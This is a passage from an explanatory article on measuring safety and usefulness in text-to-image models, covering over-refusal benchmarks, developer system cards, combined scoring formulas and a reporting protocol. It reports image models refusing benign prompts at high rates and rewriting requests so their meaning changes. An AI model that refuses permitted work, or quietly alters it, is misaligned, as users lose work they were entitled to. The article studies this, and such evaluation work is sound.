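| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3 (ChatGPT) | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than this, because Cheng and colleagues ran each candidate prompt eight times through another model, Chameleon-7B, and kept the ones it refused often. The models are also old.

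The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, and calls the trade-off fundamental. The five averages in the table give only 0.70, so the higher figure presumably comes from the paper's separate results for each model in four broad groups of prompts. That makes it harder to interpret, because refusal rates also varied by topic. All but one of the models refused sexual prompts more often than copyright prompts, both benign and unsafe. Such differences between topics raise the correlation even if no model had to become less useful to be safer.

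Some refusals did not improve safety. For prompts about illegal activities, the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3 refused 74% of the benign prompts and 67% of the unsafe ones. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%, respectively. One benign prompt about a video game on heroin smuggling was refused, while its unsafe counterpart, about real smugglers planning their routes, was not.

Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting the benign prompts to avoid refusals. For illegal activities, this cut the ChatGPT version's refusals from 74% to 3%, but people judged that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. For sexual content, 66% did. When a rewrite changes the meaning, the user gets a picture of something else, which may be worse than an open refusal.

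### What the developers report

The clearest published figures from a developer are in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator that ChatGPT gained in March 2025. OpenAI tested its filters on prompts and images alone, then added the chat model's own ability to refuse a request. The card gives success rates, which the table turns into failure rates:

| Test prompts | Unsafe output: filters only | Unsafe output: with chat refusals | Wrongful refusals: filters only | Wrongful refusals: with chat refusals |
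|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe output by 1.6 points and added 8.5 points of wrongful refusals. On the real-world scenarios, unsafe output fell by 0.3 points and wrongful refusals rose by 0.3 points. The increase in wrongful refusals from this extra layer therefore depends heavily on the prompts, and a test made of borderline requests shows a much larger increase than most users would see.

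OpenAI's 2026 system cards give more detail about safety but no longer report wrongful refusals. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports "safe output" for 99.1% of images generated from prompts designed to break the rules, counting blocked images as safe.

The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, is more useful because it separates the outcomes. The main model produced a safe image for 77.0% of such prompts, and OpenAI's filters blocked another 21.9%. Users would have seen an unsafe image for 1.09% of prompts, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. The faster version of the model showed unsafe images for 1.41%. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for version 2.6.

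Version 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which OpenAI trained to turn an unsafe request into a safe one instead of drawing it or refusing. Before filtering, 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. A safe image could be much better for users than a refusal if it keeps the harmless part of the request, but the card includes no relevance score to show whether it does.

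Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the card for the model nicknamed Nano Banana 2, lists the kinds of safety test the company ran but gives no rate of harmful output or wrongful refusal. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), from June, does the same. The first card refers readers to the underlying language model's card for content safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports "unjustified refusals" only as a change from an earlier model, and its safety tests concern text answers. Google has since moved its Google Pics app to a newer image model, Nano Banana 2.1, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*.

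### Is the trade-off a law?

Suppose a single filter gives each request a risk score and refuses everything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add refusals, so it can never catch more unsafe requests while wrongly refusing fewer benign ones. The two versions of DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT and the API, may be an example. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT used the same filters as the API with stricter settings. ChatGPT gave 15 points more safe responses than the API, but also 33 points more wrongful refusals.

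One method can be safer than another without producing less relevant images. A perfect filter in front of an unmodified model would block every unsafe prompt and leave every benign image unchanged. Real filters and removal methods fall short of this by very different amounts, so a better one can improve both safety and relevance. The DALL-E 3 API did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both of *OVERT*'s averages.

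The nine safer models that Yousaf and colleagues compared don't show a trade-off between safety and relevance either. The rank correlation between their safety and TIFA scores is 0.23, which would mean that the safer models produced slightly more relevant images, but with only nine models it can't be distinguished from zero. Safe-CLIP lost the most relevance and still let 38% of attacks through. A drop in relevance after a safety change therefore doesn't show that the model became safer.

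Some of the loss in relevance may be harder to avoid. SAGE's trouble with the "nudity" vector suggests that a model's representations of unwanted content overlap with its representations of ordinary things, such as bodies and skin. If so, it may be difficult to remove one without disturbing the other, even with a good method. SAGE's larger loss when it covered more kinds of content also suggests this overlap.

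People also disagree about which prompts are benign. In *OVERT*, Cheng and colleagues treat the educational use of copyrighted material as fair, but they accept that some companies may prefer to refuse it. A better filter can't settle that disagreement, and whichever policy a company chooses, some users will see its refusals as mistakes.

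## How should relevance and safety be reported together?

The most informative number is the share of images that are both safe and relevant, which requires testers to judge every image on both. Papers on safer image models usually report safety and relevance in separate table columns instead. Some plot one against the other, and a few combine them into a single score.

### Separate columns

*SPOT* (2026) follows the usual pattern. It reports the share of inappropriate images on three sets of unsafe prompts, then the CLIP score and FID on 3,000 COCO captions. Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, use similar columns to test a new steering method. SP-Guard spends the first ten of fifty steps estimating how risky the prompt is, then steers only the parts of the image that seem unsafe. The unsafe shares below are averages over four classifiers:

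| Method | Unsafe on I2P | Unsafe on Ring-A-Bell | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.2% | 78.5% | 0.310 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 19.5% | 74.7% | 0.308 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 15.3% | 68.0% | 0.303 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 11.6% | 52.7% | 0.296 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 10.0% | 33.8% | 0.288 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2% | 25.5% | 0.304 |

Separate columns for relevance and safety let readers see each method's tradeoff between the two. They also show that the safest method depends on the prompts, since SP-Guard ranked second for safety on I2P and first on Ring-A-Bell.

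The safety scores and the CLIP score are measured on different images, so the base model would have the best score in all three columns if it returned a grey blur for every unsafe prompt.

### A plot of one against the other

Plots of safety against relevance work best for methods with adjustable strength. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) steers image models with safety directions taken from language models. At several strengths, it plots the share of unsafe images generated from I2P prompts against the CLIP score on 300 safe prompts. Flux1-Schnell became safer gradually with little loss of relevance, while Z-Image lost relevance faster as it became much safer. A table with one strength per model wouldn't show that difference.

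A curve also lets readers compare methods at equal safety. On I2P, SP-Guard's result of 11.2% falls between those of two Safe Latent Diffusion settings. Linear interpolation between those settings gives Safe Latent Diffusion a CLIP score of about 0.294 at 11.2%, which is about 0.010 lower than SP-Guard's.

Yu and Moon's own plot instead has LPIPS on its horizontal axis. LPIPS measures how different two images look, and they use it to compare each safer image with the base model's image for the same unsafe prompt. This suits their aim of leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, but it doesn't measure relevance. A completely new picture would do badly on LPIPS even if it fit the harmless part of the prompt, and a nearly identical copy of the base model's image would do well even if the base model had drawn the wrong thing.

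### A single combined score

A combined score makes it easy to rank methods. The usual choice is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of two values. For safety $E$ and usefulness $F$, it is

$$H = \frac{2EF}{E + F}$$

This works only if a useless model gets an $F$ near zero, and CLIP scores don't fall that far. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides the safer model's CLIP score by the base model's, which is 0.315. Suppose a model outputs only noise, with a CLIP score of 0.15, and the classifier never detects the unwanted concept. The ratio is 0.15 / 0.315 = 0.48, so if $F$ were that ratio alone, the model would get an $H$ of 0.65.

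The paper's full formula does better because it includes FID:

$$F = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{C}{C_0} + \frac{\max(2D_0 - D,\ 0)}{D_0}\right]$$

$C$ and $D$ are the safer model's CLIP score and FID, and $C_0$ and $D_0$ are the base model's. The second term reaches zero when FID doubles, as it surely would for noise. That brings $F$ down to 0.24 and $H$ to 0.39, well below the 0.61 of the worst method in the paper.

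FID ignores prompts, though, so a different useless model can still score well. Suppose a model returns varied, realistic and safe photographs that have nothing to do with the prompts, and its FID matches the base model's. It would get an $H$ of 0.85, higher than five of the six methods that Fu and colleagues compare; the sixth, their own, gets 0.91.

Subtracting a floor of 0.15 from both CLIP scores before dividing them fixes the result for noise but not for the unrelated photographs. Because $F$ is an ordinary average, good image quality still makes up for the lost relevance. Relevance has to be a separate term in the harmonic mean:

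| Combined score | Noise | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and CLIP ratio | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Full formula | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Full formula with a floor | 0 | 0.67 |
| Safety, relevance above the floor, and FID as three terms | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting a floor has a precedent in tests of language models. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) subtracts the 25% accuracy expected from guessing on multiple-choice questions before comparing accuracies. By contrast, the combined score in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) uses only attack success and FID, so it has no term for relevance.

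Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, take the harmonic mean of four separate terms:

$$\text{SPQR} = \frac{4}{1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R}$$

$S$ is safety, $P$ is the CLIP score divided by that of unmodified Stable Diffusion 3, and $Q$ is image quality based on FID. $R$ is robustness, which measures whether the model stays safe after fine-tuning on harmless data.

The results for a removal method called EraseDiff show how much the combined score depends on $Q$. EraseDiff's images were so poor that ordinary fine-tuning later raised the CLIP score by 0.111 and cut FID by 217. Even so, $P$ was 0.593 before the fine-tuning. The combined score was only 0.166 because $Q$ was 0.050. With a $Q$ of 0.95, it would have been 0.78.

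$Q$ also depends on which methods are in the comparison, because the formula sets the worst FID to nearly 0 and the best to nearly 1. Adding a method with a very bad FID therefore raises the scores of most of the others.

The robustness term is also easy to misread:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

$\Delta$ is the rise in the harmfulness score after fine-tuning, in percentage points. A model that doesn't change gets only 0.5, and values near 1 mean that the model became safer. If the model that returns unrelated photographs had perfect safety, a $Q$ of 0.95 and no change after fine-tuning, its SPQR score would be about 0.65, higher than the scores of four of the eleven real methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with general data.

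The missing floor matters less for methods that work. If Stable Diffusion 3 has a CLIP score of about 0.315, subtracting a floor of 0.15 changes the ranking of those eleven methods only by swapping two that were almost tied.

A single score also combines problems that matter to different people. STEREO scored above 0.90 on safety, relevance and quality, but its SPQR score was 0.689 because its robustness was 0.383. A company that never fine-tunes its model might reasonably choose STEREO despite the low robustness score. Alam and colleagues advise reading the combined score alongside its four parts.

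### The share that is both safe and relevant

Even a well-designed formula can't recover information that its inputs have lost. In this invented example, each of four models makes 100 images:

| Model | Safe | Relevant | Safe and relevant | Safe only | Relevant only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
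| D | 95 | 85 | 81 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

Models A and B have the same safety and relevance averages, so any formula based only on those averages ranks them equally. But B gives users a good image half the time, while A never does and Model C returns black squares.

If a share $s$ of the images is safe and a share $r$ is relevant, the share that is both must lie between

$$\max(0,\ s + r - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(s, r)$$

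For model D, this figure is between 80% and 85%, so the averages nearly determine it. For models A and B, it could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

Research on stereotypes shows that this happens in practice. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, tested ways to make an image model's pictures less stereotypical. A vision-language model gave each image a stereotype rating $b$ from 0 to 5 and decided whether the image still showed the prompt ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$). The overall score gives credit only to images that show the prompt:

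$$100 \times \text{average of } Y\left(1 - \frac{b}{5}\right)$$

One steering method cut the average stereotype rating from 3.39 to 1.01, but only 23% of its images still matched the prompt. Its combined score was 14.8, compared with 27.4 for the unmodified model. Calculating that score from the average rating and the share of matching images would have given 18.5, which is too high. The published figures imply an average rating of about 1.8 for the images that still matched the prompt and 0.8 for the rest. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from images that no longer matched the prompt.

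To calculate the share of images that are both safe and relevant, testers need to decide whether each image is relevant. CLIP scores are too noisy for this, so a question-answering metric is a better choice. For an unsafe prompt, the metric should compare the image with the benign version of the prompt. Testers should also publish the shares that are safe but irrelevant, unsafe but relevant, and neither safe nor relevant, because an unsafe image may be much worse than an irrelevant one.

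### Counting refusals

Leaving refused prompts out of the average can make a model look much more relevant than it is to its users. Dai and colleagues ran each of 1,831 prompts three times, using prompts that leave a detail such as race or gender open. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned an image for 78.8% of these requests, and 98.2% of those images matched their prompts. The much older Stable Diffusion 3 always returned an image, and 77.9% matched. Counting all requests, Nano Banana 2 returned a matching image 77.4% of the time, slightly less often than Stable Diffusion 3.

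Refusals can raise the average CLIP similarity above the base model's. Suppose the base model's images score 0.33 on the easy half of the prompts and 0.29 on the hard half, for an average of 0.31. A model that refuses half of the hard prompts and scores the same on the rest averages 0.317 on the images it returns.

One way to count refusals on benign prompts is to treat each as a failure, scored as a "no" on a yes-or-no measure or given a floor value for the CLIP score. If a model refuses 20% of prompts and averages 0.31 on the rest, a floor of 0.15 lowers its overall average to 0.278. This average reflects what users get across all prompts, including the refused ones.

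The other way is to compare both models only on the prompts that both answered, and report the refusal rate beside the result. This shows how good the images are when the model returns them. It also stops a model from gaining by refusing hard prompts, because those prompts drop out of the base model's average too.

The two counts measure different things, so it is best to publish both. *JMed48k* (2026), a medical exam benchmark for vision-language models, counts refusals as wrong in its main results and gives alternatives in an appendix.

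On unsafe prompts, where refusing may be right, refusals should have their own column, separate from images that are safe but irrelevant.

### A short protocol

1. Use benign, borderline and unsafe prompts, and score both safety and relevance on all of them. COCO captions can supply the benign prompts, but *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most have little to do with the removed concept and so miss damage to similar things. After removing nudity, for example, testers should also try swimmers and marble statues. The borderline set should include harmless prompts that sound risky, such as those from Cheng and colleagues.

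2. Run dummy models through the same test. One should return a black frame, one noise and one the same stock scene every time. A fourth should return the base model's images for benign prompts in shuffled order. The dummies provide the floor for relevance and show how the safety classifier reacts to damaged images. If a combined score ranks any of them above a working model, the formula needs changing.

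3. Give every model the same prompts and, where possible, the same seeds, with several images per prompt. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) makes ten images for each I2P prompt and reports both the share of images flagged and the share of prompts with at least one flagged image. These can differ widely. If 5% of images are unsafe, anywhere from 5% to 50% of prompts could have produced one.

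4. Put error bars on the differences between models, treating all the images from one prompt as a group. Suppose two models each make one image for 1,000 prompts. On 60 prompts only the first model's image is both safe and relevant, and on 30 only the second's is. The first model leads by 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% margin of 1.9. If the success rates are 83% and 80%, ignoring the pairing would widen the margin to 3.4 points and make the lead look like possible chance.

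5. Use the CLIP score as a cheap alarm and a question-answering metric for detail, and name the CLIP version and the model that answers the questions.

6. Break the results down by category. In the tests by Yousaf and colleagues, MACE and AdvUnlearn had almost the same TIFA average, but MACE scored 54.9 on food and 55.5 on counting, while AdvUnlearn scored 68.7 and 44.5. It is safer to compare two models within a category than to compare categories, which may differ in difficulty. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, kept a prompt about illegal activities only if their filtering model refused it all eight times, but one refusal was enough for a prompt about sexual content.

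7. Have people check a random sample for both safety and relevance, without knowing which model made each image. The sample should include images that the classifier passed. Alam and colleagues had three people label 250 images and found that their classifiers flagged 10% of the safe ones and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. At those rates, a model that never made an unsafe image would still have 10% of its images flagged.

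8. For each kind of prompt, publish the share of requests that led to a refusal, a safe and relevant image, a safe but irrelevant one, an unsafe but relevant one, and one that was neither. Include the prompts and the scores for each image, so that others can apply a different formula.
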